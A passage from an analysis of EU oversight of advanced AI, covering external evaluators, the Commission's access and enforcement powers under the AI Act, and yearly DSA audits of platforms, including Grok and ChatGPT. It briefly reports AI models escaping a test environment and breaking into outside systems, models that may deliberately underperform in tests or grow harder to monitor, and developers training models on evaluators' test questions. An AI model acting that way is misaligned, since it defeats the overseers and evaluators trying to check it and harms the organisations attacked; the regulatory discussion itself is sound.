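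| Result | Risk low, but the report's evidence against misalignment inadequate | Catastrophic risk low, but the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

The disagreement about the threshold shows that developers keep most of their discretion in setting and applying thresholds. Under the Code, developers also define their own risk tiers and decide which safeguards each tier requires. A developer can therefore place a result below the threshold even when the evaluator has measured the model accurately.

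Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, similarly argues that access to a model doesn't show the regulator how its developer decided what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible without prescribing them. She also argues that the law doesn't compel developers to disclose them as decisions. This slightly overstates the case for signatories of the Code, who must justify their criteria for acceptable risk and keep track of key decisions for the AI Office. However, the Code doesn't require a common format, so the Office would struggle to compare companies' reasons for stopping testing.

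METR wasn't carrying out an evaluation under Appendix 3.5, and the final Code doesn't require an outsider to review the safety case as a whole. The closest provision, on assurance, requires someone to tell the company's board whether its risk management is adequate, with outside help only "as appropriate".

### Can an evaluator afford to disagree?

The fictional developer chooses its evaluator, can pay the evaluator's fees and decides how much the evaluator sees. Notified bodies have a similar conflict of interest, but they can lose their designation and must tell one another about certificates they refuse. Neither rule applies to external evaluators, so a developer could drop a critical evaluator after one model and hire a more lenient one for the next.

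An external evaluator also can't keep a model off the market the way a notified body can with a product, because the developer decides whether to release it. This makes the evaluator's approval less valuable to the developer, who perhaps has less reason to press for it. It also means a damning report has an effect only if the developer or the AI Office acts on it.

Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. As of 2025, METR took no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still depended on them for access. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may not get the early access to the next model that it needs to do its work.

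METR's record suggests that such dependence doesn't always silence an evaluator. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It then published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. In October it published severe criticism that Anthropic could have blocked under their agreement. Google, OpenAI and Meta also cooperated with METR's pilot study of the dangers of AI agents inside developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), although Meta hadn't signed the Code.

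But these are only the reviews that reached the public. Outsiders may never learn of reviews that a developer vetoed, so a few frank examples can't show how often evaluators hold back. METR is also unusually well known, and a developer that suppressed its findings would risk a scandal, while a five-person laboratory with one large client has much less protection against suppression.

The right to disclose redactions, as in the November review, is an easy remedy. It lets the company protect its secrets while helping readers judge how far to trust the rest. The Code could apply the same idea to evaluations before release. It currently sets no limit on how long a developer may delay publishing them.

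The AI Office is considering "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's for an extended period. They could talk to staff, read internal documents and examine models that the developer uses only in-house. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces a workshop on the subject in January 2027. The Office asks on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report, and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators.

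Embedded evaluators could check the kind of evidence that the October reviewers had to take on trust. But they might grow close to the people they assess after months of sharing an office and perhaps hoping for a job there. The Office therefore asks about rotating individual evaluators and about cooling-off periods. A ban of a year or two on joining the developer would reduce the temptation, but it would also deter some of the specialists the work needs, since developers can pay them far more than an evaluation organisation can.

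## The most capable AI models: inspection by the Commission and its appointed experts

An external evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show it, but the European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and exercises them through the AI Office.

In the examples below, the fictional developer has a yearly turnover of €2 billion and released its model on 1 June 2027, as planned. That September, a group of biologists reports that the model corrected their mistakes in a dangerous virus experiment, although the developer had rated the model's biological risk as acceptable.

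### Questions before tests

The AI Office usually begins informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Office's first choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation that the Act requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In the example, it could ask for every answer the model gave in the developer's biology tests, not just the samples in the Model Report.

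The developer writes the answers to a request for information, so the request can't reveal a danger that the developer's own tests missed. The Commission has to test the model itself to find such a danger.

### The two grounds for an evaluation

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds, after consulting the AI Board of national representatives.

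The first ground is to check whether the provider meets its obligations. The Office can use it only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so it has to request information before it tests. The second ground is to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It covers only models with systemic risk but doesn't require an earlier information request, so the Office could test the fictional model as soon as it read the biologists' report. The developer could still argue that a written question would have been enough, since the general principle of proportionality applies to both grounds.

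### How the scientific panel raises an alert

Article 92 specifically mentions one trigger for the second ground, a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. This is a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 for two years.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes, to issue an alert. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, but a request for more information makes the alert incomplete again. If the Office decides to do nothing, it closes the alert, and the regulation doesn't require it to give the panel a reason.

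The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. A third of the members (20) must support this, and the member in charge must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. Only that member and two colleagues may see the developer's answer. If the panel then voted on an alert about the fictional model, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed would come from members who had not seen the answer.

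These thresholds protect developers from an alarm raised by a handful of experts. They also slow the panel down, but the AI Office doesn't have to wait for it.

### What the Commission can demand to see

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's tests and safeguards before it requests access. If the Office is still not satisfied, the Commission adopts an access decision.

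The AI Act itself mentions only source code, "technical means and tools", and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program uses another. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, is much more specific. Access may include:

- the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training;
- the source code;
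- the computers that host the model;
- the power to inspect and change the model's internal state while someone is using it;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outsiders getting this much access to a closed model. The Commission can now demand it.

The decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set a minimum speed. Speed matters because some dangers are rare. If an answer appears on average once in 10,000 attempts, it takes 30,000 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing it, which would take three weeks at one answer a minute.

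Proportionality limits the choice of access, which must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The regulation gives no examples, but the rule might work like this for the fictional model:

| What the Commission wants to know | Access that suits the aim | Access that would be hard to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model helps with dangerous experiments | Questions and answers, with and without safeguards | The computers that host the model |
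| Whether it deliberately does badly in tests | Its internal state while it answers | The developer's security records |
| Whether a thief could copy it | The hosting computers and their defences | Its answers to biology questions |

Unlike a notified body, the Commission doesn't have to exhaust all other means before it looks inside a model, but it still has to choose the least onerous measure that works. It would therefore find tests on the developer's own servers easier to defend than a demand for a copy of the weights, which someone could steal.

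The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, engineers could read the test questions and train the model to answer just those safely. But companies also use logs to detect intruders, so without them a hacker who took over the evaluators' account could go unnoticed. The regulation lets the Commission order this only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The developer could ask to keep a record of connection times and how much data left its systems, but not of the questions.

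### Who carries out the tests

The AI Office can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can select these experts through public procurement or through a public call, which may produce a standing list for later evaluations. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider, and any earlier appointment as its evaluator. It must also consider contracts with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically excludes an expert. If a laboratory tested the fictional model for the developer in April 2027, the Commission would have to take that contract into account in October but could still appoint the laboratory, and it might have little choice because few organisations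 can test a model for biological risks.

Each expert must declare any interest that could compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members. Experts must also stay independent throughout the appointment, keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security.

The developer can't veto an expert, but it can send the Commission reasoned objections. The Commission may end an appointment if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if the developer's objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This high standard of proof should stop developers from using objections to delay a test.

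### From test results to a recall or a fine

If the experts confirm the biologists' report and the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce it. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may first offer commitments, such as limiting the model's biology functions to laboratories it has checked. The Commission can then make these commitments binding and take no further action, which would usually be the more proportionate result.

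A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Under Article 93, however, the Commission requests the recall and the developer has to carry it out. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it.

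In urgent cases the Commission can issue an order before it opens proceedings. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 allows these interim measures if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and if the developer appears at first sight to have broken the law. The Commission could, for example, stop the developer from supplying the model while the tests continue. A developer might challenge an order like this in court, because Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures and an implementing regulation can't normally create new powers.

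WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, which would be €60 million for the fictional developer. The Commission can fine developers for breaching the Act, refusing access, giving a misleading answer or failing to carry out a measure it requested. Article 101 requires it to consider the gravity and duration of the breach, as well as proportionality.

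Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets redacted. Normally, only a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the whole file unredacted, and they may not pass on what they learn.

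The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as an information request, restarts the period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

### What changed after the March draft

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026. The Future of Life Institute commented on it in April. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the broad access powers, the rule on logging and the interim measures, all of which survived in the final text. He also made seven groups of recommendations, with these results:

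| Recommendation | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Experts declare their interests over three years, and the Commission publishes the declarations | Experts must make a declaration, but the text sets no three-year period and doesn't require publication |
| The Commission must dismiss an expert who loses independence | It may do so |
| From August 2028, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months excludes an expert | Not adopted |
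| Experts may not work for a provider for 12 months afterwards | Not adopted |
| Interim measures clearly cover models already on sale, and remain possible after proceedings open | Not adopted |
| Complainants' identities stay confidential | No explicit rule |
| Clear rules on periodic penalties, which grow until a company complies | The text mentions such penalties but gives no grounds or amounts |
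| The Commission publishes summaries of evaluations, and outsiders can submit evidence | Not adopted |
| The length of an evaluation matches the model's complexity and risk | Not adopted |
| Evaluators see the model with and without its safeguards | Not explicit, but the broad access rule probably covers both |

The Commission accepted part of the advice on experts and little else. The most serious gap is the lack of a ban on later employment. An expert who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason to judge it leniently, and a declaration of past interests doesn't reveal that hope. However, Uuk wanted to let experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because few others have the necessary skills.

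The gap on interim measures matters less than it seems, because the Commission can probably also stop sales of a model that is already on the market. "Making available" in EU product law means any supply, not only the first. But the Commission would have to use the slower procedure in Article 93 if a new danger appeared after it had opened proceedings against the fictional developer.

Unless the experts' findings are published, hospitals and software companies that use the model might never learn them. The public might then know less about an official inspection than it does about METR's reviews of Anthropic, which Anthropic agreed to.

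### What the industry thinks

Industry's public comments mostly concern the Act as a whole. Companies have repeatedly argued that it slows innovation and diverts money from engineers to lawyers, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026). OpenAI has been more conciliatory in public. Its head of European policy, Tom Duff Gordon, told Bertuzzi that the company had worked closely with the Commission on implementing the Act and would continue to do so.

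The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, found the AI Office very cooperative before August 2026. But in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he writes that the Office's first "Simple request for information" was less simple than its title suggested.

Cost is a weaker objection to inspections than to the Act's general duties, because only a developer under investigation bears the cost of an inspection. Security is a stronger objection, because every outsider with access to the weights is another person a thief could bribe or hack. The developer would suffer the loss from a theft even if the Commission's expert was to blame.

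### Outside auditors for AI systems

The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, including most of those that a company builds on its own model. If the fictional developer sells a recruitment assistant based on its model, the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the assistant, as well as further powers under Article 75a. The Office can order the developer to provide access to the assistant, explain how it works and keep all relevant data.

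Under Article 75a(7) (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*), the Office may appoint independent external experts and auditors to help it. It may also borrow experts, auditors and investigators from national authorities that agree. A Spanish labour inspector and a private statistician could therefore work together to examine whether the assistant ranks women too low. The 12-month rule on contracts in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 would not apply to the statistician, because that regulation covers only models.

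The Office can inspect the developer's premises in the EU when investigating the assistant, but Articles 91 and 92, which cover its powers over the model, don't mention entering premises. Under Recital 33 of the AI Omnibus, the Office also may not use a more general power to get around the limits on its specific powers over systems.

If a national authority wants the Office to act on a system, the Office has four months under recital 34 to say whether it will. In that time, a recruiter could use the assistant on thousands of applicants.

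### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers took effect just after two serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Commission officials, however, said that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, Euronext reported.

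On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most apparently concerned copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. The Commission asked how they protect their models against theft, how they monitor them after release, and how much access they give external evaluators. A company that ignores a request receives a second one, and risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one either.

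In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, as Uuk noted in his AI Act newsletter. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By late November it had apparently not begun a formal evaluation under Article 92, and it had not announced any fine.

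The Commission has had access to at least one model by invitation. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered this access before the Commission's powers began, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. Regnier said then that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos from August "if needed".

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published on 6 October, collected criticism of the Commission's pace. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such fast changes. The newsletter also summarised a New York Times report that put the AI Office's safety unit at only about 40 people.

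The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said at a conference covered in the same newsletter that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, and called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. Regnier had insisted in September that the Act was "fully enforced", but in these statements neither of them explained how 40 people can check the answers of the world's largest AI companies.

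The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that it is recruiting. Bertuzzi reports that it also wants to draw on a pool of specialised AI safety firms. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes new channels through which whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models can report breaches. A tip from a company engineer could save the AI Office months of testing.

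The slow start is legally defensible, because proportionality favours questions over an inspection when questions are enough. But an open letter from The Future Society and other groups, which Uuk summarised in November, pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on the developers' own declarations. It called on the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations and to follow up its requests with evaluations if necessary. If the answers to the November questions leave doubts about how well OpenAI and Anthropic control their models, the Commission will have a good case for testing one of those models.

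The Commission may also lack a clear legal basis for acting on the incidents themselves. According to the New York Times report, it was unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face attack, because the Act generally exempts tests before a model's release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) nevertheless reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the fictional model had broken out of its test environment in April 2027, two months before it went on sale, the Commission could have asked the developer about the incident but might have struggled to impose a fine for it.

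## AI on very large platforms: the yearly independent audit

The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for an outside audit every year, even if nobody suspects a fault, whereas the AI Office examines a model when it has a reason to. Much of what the auditor checks is AI, because recommender systems choose the posts and videos people see, and many platforms now have a built-in chatbot.

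### Which services need an audit

The duty covers services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, once the Commission has designated them. Companies report their own user numbers. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) lists the gaming platform Roblox at 46.6 million, just above the threshold. A service that falls below it can lose its designation, as the video chat site Stripchat did in May 2025.

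The AI Act lightens duties for companies with few staff and low turnover, whereas the DSA threshold depends only on the number of users. A video platform with 40 employees and 60 million users in the EU would need the same kind of audit as YouTube. Wikipedia also needs one, although a non-profit foundation runs it. The number of users tracks risk more closely than the number of employees does, but a small company may struggle to pay for the audit.

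### What the auditor has to judge

Under Article 34, a platform must assess the systemic risks of its service every year and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors and people's health. Under Article 35, the platform must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them.

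The auditor checks compliance with these two articles and the DSA's other duties, such as labelling advertisements and handling complaints. It judges whether the platform's risk assessment was good enough rather than writing its own, so it has to notice what the platform left out.

The platform chooses the auditor, which needs expertise in risk management but, unlike a notified body, no official designation. Article 37 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, excludes firms with a conflict of interest. An auditor may not sell the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before or after the audit. It may not carry out these audits for the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions.

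The DSA doesn't require the platform to publish the fee. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a thin report reflects a small budget.

### Reasonable assurance and audit risk

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the auditing rules. As Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* notes, the final version kept the requirement of "reasonable" assurance, a financial auditing term for a high but not absolute level of confidence.

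The auditor has to keep audit risk low. Audit risk is the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion, and it has three parts. Inherent risk is the chance of a breach if the platform had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the platform's controls miss the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too.

Auditors often multiply inherent risk, control risk and detection risk to estimate the overall audit risk. Suppose a new chatbot has an inherent risk of 80% and the platform's controls miss half of all breaches. The chance of a breach that the platform hasn't caught is 40%. If the auditor wants at most a 5% chance of overlooking such a breach, its tests may miss no more than one in eight. If the controls are worthless, the tests may miss no more than one in sixteen. The regulation doesn't set these percentages, but the calculation shows why an auditor should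 test a platform with weak controls more thoroughly.

### Testing a recommender system and a chatbot

The rules define "test" broadly enough to include measurements and experiments on algorithms. The following examples are invented, and the regulation doesn't prescribe them.

To test a recommender system, an auditor could open 100 accounts registered to 14-year-olds and use half of them to watch three videos about extreme dieting. If dieting videos then made up 30% of the recommendations to those accounts and 2% to the others, the auditor would have measured an effect that the platform's written policies could not show. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns a similar danger, the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender system.

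A platform might claim that its photo-editing chatbot refuses 99.9% of requests to undress someone. The auditor could test this by making 3,000 such requests with photographs of consenting adult volunteers. If the claim is true, the auditor should expect about three failures, so fifteen would be strong evidence against it. Even a 99.9% refusal rate may not be enough. If users made 200,000 such requests a day, the chatbot would still produce about 200 images a day, so the auditor should also ask how fast the platform finds and removes them.

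An auditor can't freely repeat this experiment for images of children, because producing them is a crime. Recital 13 of the European Union's AI Omnibus leaves room for such testing only where national law provides a defence. Elsewhere the auditor would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as records from the platform's filters.

### Three opinions and a reply within a month

The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty. It is "positive" if the platform complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but should improve something, and "negative" if it did not comply. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor can't judge a point, it must explain why.

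Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must add recommendations, which EUR-Lex says address specific issues found in the audit. The platform has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any other measures it has taken. It must publish the audit report and its own report within three months of receiving the audit.

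The Commission can use a negative opinion as evidence, but it has to establish any breach itself before it can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover. A negative opinion doesn't take a service offline either.

### The results of the published rounds

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. According to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*, the other two auditors were FTI Consulting for X and Holistic AI for Wikipedia. Wikipedia was the only platform that did not receive a negative opinion.

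KPMG has published totals for both rounds in Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in its own journal.

| | First round, late 2024 | Second round, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 18 | 19 |
| Positive conclusions on single duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

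In the second round, Stripchat received a fully positive opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments. The results in the article cover only 21 of the 23 services, and it doesn't explain the other two.

KPMG sees a measurable improvement in compliance, but the figures support this less well than they seem to. The three shares add up to 100% in both years, so they apparently leave out the duties that auditors declined to judge. If one auditor finds breaches of 11 out of 100 duties, and the next declines to judge five of those 11 while nothing else changes, the negative share falls from 11% to about 6% (six out of 95) without any improvement by the platform. It isn't clear how much of the actual fall this explains, but at least one platform did move from negative conclusions to none.

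The third round was coming out as 2026 ended. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that companies now consider generative AI in connection with every kind of harm, whereas a year earlier most had called it an emerging threat. Google, for example, added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear what share of all AI-generated videos this was.

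### What auditors declined to judge

In the first round of audits, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no conclusion on the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35. The Commission was investigating all four services. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) traces the missing conclusions to guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms. The group advised its members to withhold many conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating.

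The firms say they refuse because the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The first reason has some merit, but an auditor could address it by stating which evidence it had examined. Albert cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law permits these refusals.

The practice removes the audit where it would be most useful, possibly for years. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. On 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), it preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including those with AI-generated images of public figures. The risk had remained largely unchanged in Meta's first four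 yearly reports. Meta can still contest these findings, but an auditor willing to judge Article 34 could have raised the problem two years earlier.

### Quality and independence

Where auditors did judge the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35, they mostly checked paperwork. Albert found that they asked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. KPMG reports that first-round auditors tested most duties at least partly by examining results as well as controls, so the reliance on paperwork may be greatest for these two articles. Neither article has settled benchmarks, and many auditors accepted the platform's own benchmarks.

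The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer rules on when to assess a new function before launch, but avoided the harder question of whether any particular function should have been assessed.

Other researchers found similar problems outside the risk duties. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked eight platforms' rules on labelling influencers' advertisements. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with different rigour, but found all eight platforms compliant. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined all 19 first-round reports and found significant difficulties in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) calls the reports repetitive and in many ways unambitious.

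The auditors' independence is also open to doubt. Tech Policy Press notes that many of the firms already had relationships with the platforms. EY, for instance, has long audited Meta's and Alphabet's accounts, and it also carried out the first-round DSA audits of Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Article 37 allows this because its limits on related services don't cover audits. But a firm that wants to keep a large accounting client has a reason to avoid a quarrel over a much smaller DSA audit contract.

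An auditor can disagree with its client on substance, as FTI Consulting did with Pornhub. Pornhub refuses to verify the age of all its visitors and argues that verification would drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument and in 2026 found the site non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. The Commission had been investigating Pornhub on the same subject since May 2025, so an auditor can reach a conclusion while an investigation is still open.

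### What the audits of X had covered

X is the social network formerly called Twitter, and Grok is a chatbot made by X's parent company, xAI. X began adding Grok to its platform in 2024. That December it made Grok and its image generator free for all users.

FTI audited X in the first round and was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on the risk duties. X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. It claimed to have a separate assessment of the data risks but didn't produce it. X's policy was to leave borderline posts online but show them to fewer people. FTI also objected that X treated this policy only as a safeguard, when it could create risks as well.

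X refused to carry out these recommendations because the Commission was already investigating it and might reach different conclusions. X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

The law allows a platform to change auditors, and some EU rules on financial audits require a change after a number of years. Albert infers that X wanted an auditor it could expect to stay silent. The second report made no finding where the first had found non-compliance. X published the second report in late November 2025, about a month before users began documenting sexualised images of children that Grok had made.

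Grok was also missing from the documents that the auditors were meant to check. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three yearly risk reports mentioned the chatbot as a potential risk. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a "related system", which Article 34 also covers.

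### The images and the Commission's investigation

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress that person. Jones (2026) reported in *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot* that many of the images showed women and minors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

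The Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), for the chatbot Grok it must establish whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of the chatbot's functions, including illegal content and gender-based violence. It must also establish whether X made a separate assessment before launching functions with a critical impact and sent it to the Commission.

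The second question may be easier to answer, because the Commission can compare the date of each launch with the date of any assessment without deciding how safe an image generator should be. It would be hard for X to maintain that it didn't expect a critical impact from a free tool that alters photographs of real people on a network with tens of millions of users.

The Commission also extended an investigation it opened in December 2023 to cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommender system. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* explains that the Commission can request information, conduct interviews and inspections, and order interim measures. It can also accept binding commitments from X.

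In early December 2026 the Grok investigation was still open. In July the Commission had settled part of a dispute with X that didn't concern Grok, when it accepted X's plans to correct some of the faults behind a €120 million fine, as reported in Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). That fine, from December 2025, concerned X's blue check marks, advertising archive and data for researchers.

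xAI announced restrictions on image generation in January, but in June dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Grok.com is the chatbot's own website, which is harder to treat as part of X than the version of Grok built into the social network.

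X acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that AI features make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. Scott and Jahangir found that X mostly presents this as a danger from images made elsewhere. An auditor who accepted that description would check how X removes deepfakes made with other companies' tools and might never test X's own image generator.

### Why the audit comes first for AI built into platforms

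Recital 32 of the AI Omnibus makes the DSA's risk assessments, safeguards and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI built into a very large platform or search engine. The Commission should therefore start with the documents the platform already has to prepare. The AI Office can still use its own investigative powers afterwards.

The main reason is to avoid doing the same work twice, as with the single assessment of AI in medical devices. The AI Act already applied this idea to general-purpose models. Under recital 118, a platform that meets the DSA's risk duties for a model built into its service is presumed to meet the matching duties in the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover.

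Most recommender systems and chatbots are not high-risk under the AI Act, so they need no conformity assessment. For many of them, the DSA audit is the only regular outside check.

But this approach depends on a complete file. The AI Office would have learned nothing about Grok from X's reports, and BDO's audit wouldn't have revealed the omission. The audits also come late for products that change every few weeks. The third round was the first that could cover the images of December 2025, and its reports were due almost a year later. An auditor could catch some such omissions by comparing the platform's list of assessed systems with every AI function that users can open.

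Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act's ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images has given the Commission a more direct rule for chatbots like Grok. The provider of a general chatbot breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and there are no adequate safeguards. Recital 12 of the AI Omnibus lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, filters and procedures for reporting misuse. The AI Office can enforce the ban by examining what the chatbot produces and how well the safeguards work, without having to show that X's risk assessment was poor.

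Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing ones. Unlike the DSA's audits, the ban covers providers of any size, including makers of "nudify" apps with few users. Her objection is stronger for Grok on X. The DSA already required X to assess these risks before launch, and after ten months the Commission still hadn't decided whether X had done so.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

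On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated a chatbot in its own right for the first time, classifying ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Only Google Search and Bing had previously been in that category. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function.

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching the web, so the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". It is uncertain whether the audit has to cover answers given without a search. A user who asks for the latest research on a medicine may trigger a web search, while one who confides suicidal thoughts may get a reply from the model alone.

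Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", the term Vergnolle relies on for Grok. If the Commission defines the term in its decision on X, OpenAI will know better what to assess.

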